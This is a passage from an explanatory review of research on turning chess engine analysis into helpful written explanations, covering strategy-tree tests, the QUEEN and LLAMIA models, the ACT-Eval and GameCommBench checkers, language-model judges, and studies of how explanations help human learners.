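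A version written from the main line alone mentions only the first reply, so it doesn't help a player who faces one of the others.

Cui and colleagues grade a description by having a player play the puzzle with the text in view. In the main experiments, the player is another language model. After the player's first move, Stockfish picks the three best replies, and the player answers each one separately. Stockfish scores the three resulting positions, and play continues from the one that is worst for the player. Lichess's formula then converts the score of the final position into a win probability. In a five-ply puzzle, the player makes seven decisions instead of the 13 needed to follow every branch.

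They use noughts and crosses to show why one line of play is a poor test. Suppose the second player wins if possible, blocks if necessary, and otherwise prefers the centre, then a corner, then a side. This player draws against an opponent who starts in the centre. But if the opponent starts in a corner and then takes the opposite one, the second player takes a third corner. The opponent then wins by taking the last corner, which creates two threats at once.

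The test can still miss weaknesses, since a fourth reply might do more damage than the three it includes. Stockfish also ranks the replies assuming that the player will answer them well. A poor move that sets a trap may therefore be left out, even though it might be the reply most likely to defeat someone following the text.

### How much a written plan helped

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 100 Lichess puzzles with two OpenAI models as players. One was o3, which had won a chess tournament for language models in 2025, and the other was the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In the results below, o3 wrote the plans, and each figure is an average over five runs.

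| What the player received | Result for o3 | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's themes | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Written plan | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Written plan after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Raw strategy tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's moves, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The first written plan closed 75% of the gap between o3's unaided play and Stockfish's, and the raw tree closed 90%. Theme names didn't help o3, whose score dropped slightly to 0.611, well within the variation between runs of about 0.04. A player given only the word "fork" still has to work out which piece to move, where to move it, and what to do if the opponent escapes. The word may still help a player who wouldn't otherwise have looked for a fork, and gpt-oss-120b did improve from 0.195 to 0.320 with theme names.

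When o3 wrote descriptions from the theme names without the tree, gpt-oss-120b's result rose to 0.475, partly because o3 had added concrete moves of its own. But these moves were unreliable. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, both models recommended captures with the black queen, although Black's only legal capture was to take the rook with the king.

Adding the theme names to the tree didn't help either. o3 scored 0.793 with plans written from both, slightly less than with plans written from the tree alone. In the printed examples, the writer tends to attach the concepts to the list of moves instead of using them to shorten it. A good coach might say "keep exchanging pieces, because you are a rook ahead" and cover several branches at once.

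Turning the tree into prose loses some detail, but revision can restore it. Cui and colleagues had a language model criticise and rewrite each description for up to three rounds. With o3 as both writer and critic, the revised plans worked as well as the raw tree for o3 and better than it for gpt-oss-120b. The loss before revision, from 0.851 to 0.813, was only about as large as the variation between runs.

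Revising a plan only helps if the critic is competent. When gpt-oss-120b wrote and criticised the plans, o3's result fell from 0.795 before revision to 0.678 after it. That is slightly worse than the 0.698 o3 got with no plan, when it had its own moves criticised and tried again. In the rook puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's revised text was much longer and ended with the conclusion that Black was lost, when Black was winning easily.

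The main advantage of prose is that it grows more slowly than the tree. When the tree for the rook puzzle went from one opponent reply to five, its moves rose from 3 to 11, but the text only about doubled. With six replies per turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read, and a person would give up much sooner. The writer saves space by cutting narration, but in longer puzzles it sometimes leaves out whole branches, which could include the one the player needs.

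A second set of 30 puzzles, from a children's book on tactics, shows how much the choice of test matters. When the opponent played only Stockfish's best replies, o3 with a written plan scored 0.722, the same as perfect play. When the test looked for the most damaging of three replies, the same plans gave 0.619. The main-line test would have made the plans look faultless. (People also played these puzzles, and "Fitting the advice to novices and experts" compares their results.)

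The reader's skill matters even when the text contains the answer. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment in xiangqi (Chinese chess), which o3 plays badly. The raw tree raised its score from 0.083 to 0.453, while perfect play scored 0.651. If o3 had looked up its moves in the tree, it should have come nearly as close to perfect play as it did in chess. It seems to have used the tree partly as a hint and relied on its own poor judgment for the rest. The scores therefore measure how useful a description is to one kind of player, and results with language models may not carry over to people.

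### QUEEN, a writer connected to the engine's network

QUEEN, the model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, reads the activations inside Leela's network, whereas a strategy tree passes on only the engine's moves. In QUEEN, a small general-purpose language model writes the text. Extra layers connect it to Leela's network, so it can use information from any stage of Leela's processing as it generates each word.

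To teach the language model what the activations meant, Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers on questions about the board whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about which pieces stood where, and the next were about possible moves, captures and checks. Later questions covered the same topics for the position after one to eight further moves. By the end, the model answered more than 99.9% of the simplest questions correctly and 96% of the hardest.

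This stage was essential. After it, the researchers trained the model on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping only the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonable move. The resulting model avoided a serious mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The rate was 1.3% for a version that skipped the board questions and 9.7% for one that read a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations. Those two versions had learned from the explanations how to write about chess, but they still could not choose moves well.

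QUEEN then improved through seven rounds of a procedure that resembles minimax carried out in words. In each round, the model explains a position, suggests three promising moves, and explains the positions they lead to. If the move recommended in one of these later explanations is a mistake, the procedure restarts from that position. Once all three explanations are sound, another language model merges them into a single explanation of the earlier position and is instructed not to add chess ideas of its own.

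The merged text must recommend the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If the positions after the three moves are worth +1.50, +0.40 and −0.90 to the opponent, it must recommend the third, and the analysis of the other two explains why they are inferior. The researchers keep the merged explanation only if its main line is better than the one the model first gave, judged at the point where the two lines differ. They then train the model on it. After each round, the model can describe consequences that it previously had to find by playing out the moves.

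QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730. It fell once along the way, from 2539 to 2434, but this may be chance because each estimate comes from only 32 games, with a margin of error of at least 100 points in either direction. The total gain of 915 points is far too large to be chance. QUEEN's final rating was also higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201). On ordinary positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its predicted main lines contained no serious mistakes.

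Better play did not bring equally good prose. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5:

| Quality | QUEEN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the variations | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Correct use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

QUEEN scored below 3 for concepts on the judge's scale, where even a 3 allows serious errors about motifs. One of its printed explanations says a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although no knight starts there. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that the merging step passes such errors along. The procedure compares moves with Stockfish's evaluations but doesn't check whether a "fork" is really a fork. The judge also graded its own explanations, so its high marks for itself may be inflated. No learner used QUEEN's explanations in these tests.

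In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were nearly as good as the best, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's network 53.8% of the time. This shows that QUEEN makes some choices of its own rather than just explaining Leela's, but not that the reasons in its text produced those choices.

In a variant of the experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. For each move, a program described up to three of the evaluation terms that changed most. It also used a version of Maia to include tempting human mistakes, so that the text could explain what was wrong with them. The model trained on these templates started at a rating of 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds of improvement, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same stage. Strong play therefore didn't require fluent examples from a leading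 language model, though the ratings don't show which version explains better.

### LLAMIA and what score changes miss

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also connects a language model to Leela's activations, and compares it with a version trained without this connection. Both versions can request Leela's analysis of the current position or of the position after a hypothetical move. The text-only version receives the best moves with their probabilities and evaluations. LLAMIA, the full version, receives the same text and a compressed form of the activations.

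Among other tasks, the two versions wrote commentary on whole games. They learned from about 1,900 games narrated on the chess commentator Agadmator's YouTube channel. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o rated LLAMIA's commentary at 0.75 and the text-only version's at 0.40. Because both versions were trained to score well on this kind of rating, part of each score may reflect skill at getting high ratings, and the gap between the scores is more informative than either score alone.

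The two versions also differed in which moves they discussed at length. The text-only version followed changes in the engine's score. It overemphasized drifts of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and passed over sacrifices and quiet winning moves. LLAMIA gave a full paragraph to moves that changed the character of the position and a short clause to routine ones. S I and colleagues observed this when reading the output but give no counts, so its frequency is unknown.

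An engine's score already assumes that the best move will be played, so changes in the score show mistakes better than achievements. A small change may only reflect a deeper search.

A program could also find the achievements by measuring how much better a move is than the second-best move and how likely people are to find it. Suppose a quiet move keeps White at +2.00, every alternative drops the evaluation to 0.00, and a human-move model predicts that only 5% of players at White's level would find it. The score doesn't change when White plays the move, but the large gap and low probability both mark it as worth explaining. Neither measure is enough by itself, because an obvious recapture can also have a large gap, and an unusual move may be no better than five others.

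Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two versions' comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72% of 180 judgments. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA's comments 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, compared with 3.2 and 2.5 for the text-only version. One player said the text-only commentary was right that White was better but gave no reason.

After reading the comments, the players also estimated who was ahead, which comes closer to testing whether the text helped. In simple positions, their estimates matched Stockfish's about equally well with either version. In complex ones, the correlation with Stockfish was 0.69 after LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after the text-only version's and 0.15 without any commentary. But there were only five positions at each level of difficulty. A comment could also raise the correlation by stating that White was winning, even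 if the reader understood the position no better.

S I and colleagues conclude that turning an engine's knowledge into text is itself the bottleneck, but their experiment tested only one kind of summary. The text-only version received mainly a list of leading moves with numbers, which left out much that a commentator needs. Cui and colleagues brought o3 close to perfect play with strategy trees, which are also text. Still, the useful information may be hard to write down at all for some tasks, such as predicting which puzzles people will find interesting. On that task, LLAMIA's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with players' votes, compared with 0.08 for the text-only version.

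Access to the activations also changed how the model used the engine. For commentary, LLAMIA most often tried a hypothetical move, requested a new analysis and compared the two positions, whereas the text-only version usually adopted the engine's first choice. Comparing positions supplies the material for a contrastive explanation. But the player still receives only sentences, and even a well-informed writer can leave out the crucial reply.

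### Coaching tools in use

The website in the 12-week club trial is a working coach that explains the idea behind the best move. But it suggests only one continuation, which has the weakness that Cui and colleagues' test exposes. If the opponent replies differently, the player has to ask again.

Cost limits how much analysis a tool can put into each answer. Bhaskar and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 per game at a high reasoning setting, which a review site could hardly spend on every game. Smaller specialised models are more practical, and LLAMIA's largest version took about 1.4 seconds per request on data-centre hardware. A tool can also save money by writing a full plan only for the two or three positions that decided the game.

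### One position, three explanations

Suppose White has a king on g1 and pawns on a5, b5 and c5. Black has a king on g4 and pawns on a7, b7 and c7. Material is equal, and it is White's turn.

An engine might show +8.00 and this main line: White's b-pawn advances to b6, Black's a-pawn captures it, White's c-pawn advances to c6, Black's b-pawn captures it, and White's a-pawn advances to a6. Nothing can stop that pawn from becoming a queen. The player now knows that White is winning and how to start. But if Black makes the first capture with the c-pawn instead, and White still pushes the c-pawn as in the memorised line, Black's b-pawn takes it, leaving White with one blocked pawn against three.

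**The theme name.** This pattern is called a pawn breakthrough, which means that White gives up pawns so that another can get past. An experienced player may need only the name, but a beginner could easily start with an outside pawn, which gives Black time to stop all three pawns.

The **conditional plan** reads, "Push the middle pawn to b6. If Black's a-pawn takes it, push your c-pawn. If Black's c-pawn takes it, push your a-pawn. When Black's b-pawn captures the second pawn, your last one has a clear path. If Black declines either offer, capture a pawn with the one you just pushed, then queen it on your next move."

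This plan covers every reply that matters, and a player can remember it as one idea: after the first capture, push the pawn on the other side. To use it in another game, the player also needs to know when it fails. The last pawn needs three more moves after its path is clear, so Black's king must be too far away to catch it. If Black's king were on e7 instead of g4, Black could take with the c-pawn and the king would arrive in time to stop White's last pawn.

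## Checking explanations for errors and omissions

The plan for the pawn breakthrough would read just as well if it wrongly had White start with an outside pawn, or if it left out the warning about Black's king. A learner who needs the plan doesn't know enough to notice either mistake. A review site can't pay a master to read every comment, so a program has to do much of the checking.

Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval, a program that checks comments on a single move for false statements, missing ideas and wrong verdicts. They published it in August 2026.

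### Splitting a comment into checkable claims

A language model first splits the comment into atomic claims, statements about the position that a program can check separately, and divides these into sub-claims where necessary. Each claim has to include the moves that lead up to it. Suppose a comment says that White's knight captures on d7, Black's knight moves to h5, and White can then take the bishop on g6. The claim "White can take the bishop" needs the two earlier moves, because without them a program would look for the capture in the wrong position.

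GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, then checks the sub-claims with more than 15 tools. These can identify the piece on a square, list the squares a piece attacks, play out a variation or ask Stockfish for an evaluation. In one example, a queen moves from b1 to e4, and the comment makes three statements about it:

| Sub-claim | What the tools return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The move puts the queen in the centre | The queen has moved from b1 to e4 | True |
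| Qe4 attacks the bishop on b4 | b4 is not among the squares the queen attacks | False |
| The queen prepares to invade along the e-file | A pawn on e5 blocks the file | False |

A reader could easily believe the second statement, since the queen and the bishop are on the same row and only a piece on c4 or d4 blocks the attack. Two of the three sub-claims are false, and ACT-Eval rejects the whole claim if even one is false. It doesn't count claims such as "White's pieces are better coordinated", because no tool can verify them.

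A comment can pass this check and still omit the main reason a move is good. In another position, Black's queen gives check on h4. White's king must go to g1 to avoid immediate checkmate, and Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2, again with check. That capture moves the rook off the diagonal between the two queens, so Black takes White's queen next. One comment described the exposed king, the mating threats and the rook's control of the g-file. Its claims were defensible and its praise for the move was right, but it left out the rook capture that wins the queen.

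To catch such omissions, ACT-Eval compares the true claims with points that experts made about the same move. The comment above covers none of those points. Hebbar and colleagues collected expert points for 125 positions, 75 from a classic textbook and 50 from annotated games in the 2026 Candidates tournaments. Another 200 test cases, which have no expert comments, pair each of 100 positions once with the engine's best move and once with a mistake that Maia-2 predicts for players rated 2000.

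Finally, ACT-Eval compares the comment's verdict on the move with the engine's. A comment that gives no verdict passes if the move was good but fails if the move was a mistake.

### Fewer errors, but many missing ideas

Hebbar and colleagues asked language models to explain each move to a club player, with and without access to the tools.

| Model | Tools | False sub-claims | Expert points covered | Detection of bad moves (F1) |
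|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2% | 44.0% | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4% | 58.3% | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 10.0% | 58.2% | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.7% | 48.2% | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7% | 30.1% | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.6% | 53.2% | 83.9 |

Tools reduced the share of false sub-claims for every model. GPT-5.4 improved much less on a stricter measure, which counts a claim as correct only if none of its sub-claims are false. Its share of fully correct claims rose from 53.9% to 59.4%. One possible reason is that comments written with tools include more details in each claim, which creates more chances for error.

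The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of moves a model called bad that were bad) and recall (the share of bad moves it called bad). Accuracy would be misleading here because 224 of the 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves were good, so a model that called every move good would be right 84.5% of the time while missing every bad one. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but only five of them were among the 41 bad moves in the test. That gives a precision of 12.8%, a recall of 12.2% and an F1 of 12.5. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six bad ones. With tools, GPT-5.4 called 43 moves bad, including all 41 bad moves, for an F1 of 97.6.

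One of the tools returns Stockfish's verdict on the move, so this improvement shows that GPT-5.4 can look up the verdict and report it correctly. It is little evidence of the model's own chess ability.

Coverage is harder to fix. GPT-5.4's coverage stayed at about 44%, and no model covered more than 58.3%. Gemini's coverage fell with tools because the model often used up its ten rounds of tool calls before writing anything. Among the comments it did produce, coverage was 60.3%. The model still has to judge whether a fact confirmed by tools, such as an attack on a square, matters.

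The models also missed different things. Picking the best comment for each position from all the models and settings would have given coverage of 83.1%. Using several comments instead of one may therefore help, although picking the best one required knowing the experts' points in advance.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published ACT-Eval results for them. The closest newer figures come from a different test, reported by Bhaskar and colleagues in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's first move avoided a serious mistake in 86.8% of ordinary positions, but only 61.5% of its main lines contained no serious mistakes. Looking several moves ahead therefore remains a weakness. Without tools, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 also tended to go wrong in long variations, while the smaller models often put pieces on the wrong squares.

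Training can reduce such errors too. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, used a similar checker on comments by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its error rate fell from 61.5% to 39.0% after practice in writing comments, and to 23.2% when it first learned to choose moves, recognise legal ones and work out the board after a move. Even then, only about half of its claims were correct.

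### Language models as judges

A simpler method is to have a language model score each comment, as in GCC-Eval, which Kim and colleagues developed for their concept-guided commentary. The model receives the engine's analysis and a human comment for reference, then gives scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and completeness.

Hebbar and colleagues ran ACT-Eval and GCC-Eval on 1,948 comments. ACT-Eval found that at least half the sub-claims were false in 451 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 33.5% of those 451 comments a 4 or 5 for relevance, and 14.0% a 4 or 5 for completeness. One comment averaged 4.9 although two of its three main claims were false.

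The marks mostly reflected which model had written the comment. GPT-5.4 without tools got high marks for relevance on 96.9% of all its comments and 96.9% of those that were mostly wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the shares were 7.4% and 8.0%. GCC-Eval therefore distinguished fluent models from clumsy ones, but not a model's correct comments from its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues had validated the method by showing that its marks correlate with people's ratings, but such a correlation can arise simply because both the judge and the people prefer the better systems.

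Part of the problem is what the judge is asked to rate. A false statement can be relevant to a move, so a judge may correctly give it a high score for relevance, but that score shouldn't be treated as evidence that the statement is true.

Model judges are more accurate when they can see relevant evidence. *Hallucinations on the Board* tested this with 29 false claims that all four of its human annotators had confidently rejected. GPT-5.4 missed 48% of the claims without tools and 21% with tools. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar effect outside chess, using 1,100 claims that people had labelled. A leading model that couldn't see the source text was about 12 percentage points less accurate than a mid-range model that could. Judges without the source also raised far more false alarms, marking 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong.

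Checkers still need some expertise even when they have evidence. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that agreement between language models and specialists in dietetics and mental health varied widely with the question, and recommends keeping specialists involved.

### Errors that ACT-Eval misses

Four players with Lichess blitz ratings from 1800 to 2200 judged 50 claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with those verdicts 69% to 83% of the time, and with each other 73% to 91% of the time. But ACT-Eval had rejected 35 of the 50 claims, so a player who called every claim false would have agreed with it 70% of the time.

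ACT-Eval's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. Strict scoring accounts for some of this gap, because a claim that a player called "mostly correct" counted as incorrect. The sample was also small, with only 15 accepted claims. Even so, the published error rates are probably too low. For now, a rejection is a good reason to correct or delete a sentence, but an acceptance is only a weak reason to trust it.

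ACT-Eval also rejects some valid claims. One comment said that after Black's knight goes to c6, White cannot prevent it from reaching b4. The judge tried several replies by White and found that the knight could still go to b4. This supported the claim, but the judge marked it false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a second judge, tested the pawn move that would guard b4, found that the move seriously weakened White's position, and accepted the claim. The tools had returned correct information to both judges.

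The two judges ranked three models in the same order but gave different error rates. Gemini found errors in 3.2% of its own sub-claims, while GPT-5.4 found errors in 7.5% of them. Some of that gap comes from valid claims that GPT-5.4 misread, but favouritism could also contribute.

ACT-Eval judges coverage more strictly than people do. It credited a sample of comments with 33% of the expert points, while two annotators credited them with 41% and 47%. The expert points for each position also come from a single source, so a comment that explains a different but equally sound plan gets no credit.

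### GameCommBench and the links between claims

In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. They sort the text into description, analysis and background because each is prone to different errors. They check whether descriptions match the events that human commentators mentioned, and whether background facts are accurate and relevant.

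For analysis, a language model turns the text into a network of statements joined by links such as "because" and "if". Another step checks every statement and every link against the game. Take the sentence "Black's king goes to b8, nearer the corner, so the game is a draw", about the Fischer endgame. Both statements are true, but the "so" is wrong, because Black draws by taking the opposition and not by approaching the corner. The score is the share of statements and links that hold up:

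(true statements + valid links) / (all statements + all links)

Here it is (2 + 0) / (2 + 1), or 67%. ACT-Eval also checks a stated cause when it is part of a single claim, but GameCommBench checks the reasoning from one sentence to the next. A second measure, depth, is the length of the longest chain of reasoning without an error.

The six models averaged 0.246 for the correctness of their analysis across all five games. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.439, well below the human commentators' 0.78, though its chains of valid reasoning were slightly longer than theirs (0.318 against 0.28 on the depth scale).

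These scores understate what the models can do, because Zheng and colleagues ran them with minimal reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a sample of chess and Go positions rose from 0.206 to 0.532. GPT-5.4's rose from 0.250 to 0.364, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's hardly changed.

The checking relies on a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts on links matched human verdicts 81.4% of the time. In the descriptive scores, an accurate remark counts as incorrect if the human commentator didn't mention the event, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the description was false.

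### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation can be true, complete, faithful to the engine's own computation, and helpful to a reader. The Fischer endgame shows how it can have some of these qualities but lack others.

- "King to b8 draws" is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the opposition and the three squares that Black must guard.
- A full account of the opposition is true and complete. It isn't faithful if the engine took the result from a tablebase, since the idea of opposition plays no part in looking up an answer.
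- "The tablebase lists b8 as a draw and the other four moves as losses" is faithful, but no help in the next game.
- "Always take the opposition" is false as a general rule, yet it would probably save some games for a beginner who otherwise rushes the king forward.

No single test covers all four:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ACT-Eval, false sub-claims | Truth, where tools can settle the matter |
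| ACT-Eval, verdict on the move | Truth of the verdict, but not of the reasons |
| ACT-Eval, expert points | Completeness, compared with one expert source |
| GameCommBench, analysis | Truth, including the links between statements |
| Press and Golubev's generalization score | Whether a reason also holds in new positions |
| Parfenova's test with hidden moves | Whether the text fits the chosen move |
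| Interventions inside a network | Faithfulness |
| Cui and colleagues' puzzle test | Helpfulness while the reader has the text |

The word "faithful" is especially confusing because researchers use it in different senses. Zheng and colleagues call an analysis faithful if the game supports it. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. Neither definition requires the text to give the engine's actual reasons.

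Parfenova hid the moves named in an explanation and asked a model to guess which move it was meant to justify. Working from its own explanations, GPT-4.1-mini identified the move it had chosen 38% to 40% of the time, but the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time. Llama 3.3 identified the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the explanation added, and 68% when the moves were left visible, so the explanations helped Llama very little apart from naming the move. These were older models, and Parfenova treats the test as indirect evidence because an explanation can fit a move perfectly without describing how the model chose it.

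*The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that showing a network uses an idea requires changing that idea inside the network and observing the effect on the output. Lin and colleagues did this when they switched off Leela's feature for the pawn on g2, and the network then found the checkmate. The same method could test written explanations. If a comment attributes Leela's move to king safety, a researcher could suppress the activations that represent king safety and see whether the move becomes less likely. If nothing changes, the comment may still be sound chess analysis, but it probably doesn't describe why Leela chose the move.

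Most commentary programs can't meet this standard because the component that writes the text receives only moves and scores, and has to supply the reasons itself. S I and colleagues use the term "verbalization debt" for the burden of conveying an engine's output as text.

Making a comment more complete can make it less helpful. ACT-Eval weights every expert point equally, but a beginner may need only one of five points and lose track of it among the others. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that a point's importance depends on the reader's level, and they did not test whether the comments helped anyone play better.

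## Fitting the advice to novices and experts

A program can check whether a comment is true, but testing whether it helps requires looking at the reader's later moves. Cui and colleagues ran such a test with 30 university students and 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student played ten puzzles with no help, ten with the book's solution on the screen, and ten with a plan that o3 had written from a strategy tree. They rotated the puzzles so that each kind of help covered all 30.

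The scores below are win probabilities for the final position, and perfect play would score 0.722. The first table shows results against the most damaging of three replies. Twenty-five of the students reported a Chess.com rating.

| Player | No text | Book's text | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
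| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

The second table shows results when the opponent played only the engine's best replies.

| Player | No text | Book's text | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 |
| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 |
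| o3 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped, but the students still played far from perfectly, even with the solution in front of them. The book closed about a third of the gap against the most damaging replies, and o3's text closed about a quarter.

It isn't clear which text was better. The standard deviation among students was 0.12 to 0.13, much larger than the differences between the texts. If that is the spread of 30 independent scores, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.03. The book's lead of 0.018 in the first table and o3's lead of 0.031 in the second could both be chance. The improvements over no text are 2.3 to 4.6 standard errors, so they are much firmer. (The same students played under every condition, so a paired analysis might be more precise.)

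With o3's text, the weakest group scored 0.556 on the main line, almost level with the strongest group playing unaided. Against the most damaging replies, they scored only 0.453, which left them 0.10 behind. They may have been able to copy the main moves without knowing what to do when the opponent replied differently, though the rating groups had only about eight players each, with standard deviations usually around 0.1.

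### Why a model's text may not suit a person

In one puzzle, White's queen can capture a knight on d5. If Black's queen recaptures, White's knight goes to c7, where it attacks the king and queen at once, and White wins the queen back. The book explains this in one sentence, while o3's explanation is about three times as long and covers three replies.

o3 also calls the knight on d5 a pawn. For two of the replies, it says that Black has defended the queen on d7 but that White can take it and finish "a full queen ahead". Black could normally recapture a defended queen, which would leave White only a knight ahead. One participant noticed that the machine-written texts contained false statements.

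A language model can probably ignore such errors more easily than a beginner. It receives an exact record of the position and can play "queen takes d5" even if the text misnames the piece there. A long list of variations also takes a model little effort to process, while a person has to picture each one. Cui and colleagues cite other research in which language models preferred text written by language models. The students may also have found the book's single idea easier to apply to replies the book didn't mention. The trial didn't test these explanations separately.

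Against the most damaging replies, o3's text raised o3's own score by 0.232 and the students' by only 0.076, so models may be poor stand-ins for human readers. Newer models may write better plans, but a model's high score after reading them would still be weak evidence of how much a person gains.

### Reasons that novices could use

The students had the text in view throughout, but Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, also tested players after taking the help away. Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played short endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games alone, three with help, and three more alone, always from new positions. White could force a win in fewer than five moves, and the player had ten moves to do it.

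One of the four groups received no help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The third saw the highlighted move with a reason drawn from Stockfish's evaluation, which was then still a sum of named terms. A program converted the terms to a common scale and turned the largest into a sentence about something like mobility or a passed pawn. If a player proposed a move in the bottom third of the engine's ranking, the program gave a reason against it. The fourth group received the same kind of help, plus reasons that mentioned an immediate capture, a check or a coming checkmate.

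Only the fourth group did significantly better than the group without help, both in results and in the average rank of its moves. It also won more than the group with highlighted moves, though its moves did not rank significantly higher. Neither highlighting the best move by itself nor adding reasons from the evaluation alone helped significantly.

The fourth group's advantage makes sense, because a beginner can understand what a move achieves from "this leads to checkmate", while a change in mobility may mean nothing to them. But the third and fourth groups did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't prove that the extra reasons made the difference. With about 15 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The method is now mainly of historical interest, because Stockfish's evaluation no longer has named terms.

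*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful reasons with empty ones. Online workers practised up to ten puzzles on forks and pins, then tried five more without help. (A pin immobilises a piece because moving it would expose a more valuable one.) When a worker made a mistake during practice, the program recommended the right move. One group got no reason for the recommendation, the second got empty reasons such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third got specific ones, such as that a pawn forked the king and rook.

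The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and few mistakes:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × seconds taken)

| Reason given in practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Specific | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The test score depended on speed as well as accuracy, so a player who found both moves of a puzzle without a mistake would score 0.129 after 30 seconds but 0.102 after 48. Specific reasons led to significantly better scores than empty reasons, but not significantly better scores than no reasons. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly to remove unfinished puzzles and guessing, which makes the comparison less reliable.

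The participants couldn't tell which explanations were good. The groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction and for how well the program explained its moves. A review site that asks beginners whether they liked a comment could therefore keep empty comments. The group with empty reasons scored significantly better in practice than the group with none, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that these reasons gave people confidence without teaching them anything.

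### Choosing one tip

A beginner can't remember every correction from a game, so a program has to choose which ones to give. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) studied this choice in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, using a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. The workers have different strengths, so it is sometimes better to leave one idle than to give them a task they do slowly.

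The researchers first recorded how people played without tips. A program then considered simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action" and chose the one with the highest average value of

Q(s, a)

Here s is a recorded situation, and a is the rule's action if the rule applies or the person's own action if it doesn't. Q is the result of taking that action and then playing perfectly. The chosen rule corrects mistakes that make the result much worse, even if other mistakes are more frequent.

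The same calculation could be used to choose advice for a chess player from their games. Suppose one rule would have raised the win probability of 12 moves by one percentage point each, and another would have raised that of three moves by nine points each. The second rule would have gained 27 points in total, and the first only 12. But Q is calculated as if all later play were perfect, and Narayanan and colleagues showed that this can mislead club players, so a chess version should use the results expected at the player's own level.

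New players received the program's tip, a tip chosen by experienced players, a tip based on the best strategy's most common actions, or no tip. In the easier version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds. By the last round, 35% of those with the program's tip played perfectly, compared with 24% of those without a tip.

In the harder version, which 1,011 people played, the chef left after two rounds and the best strategy changed. The program's tip was now "Server should cook twice". This seemed wrong to many players because the server cooks slowly, but 19% of those who received it were playing perfectly by the end, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

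The tip based on common actions, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was also part of the best strategy, yet people who received it did worse than people with no tip. It concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and didn't address the cooking that was causing the delays. In chess, a true comment about a small endgame inaccuracy could similarly distract a player from the blunder that decided the game.

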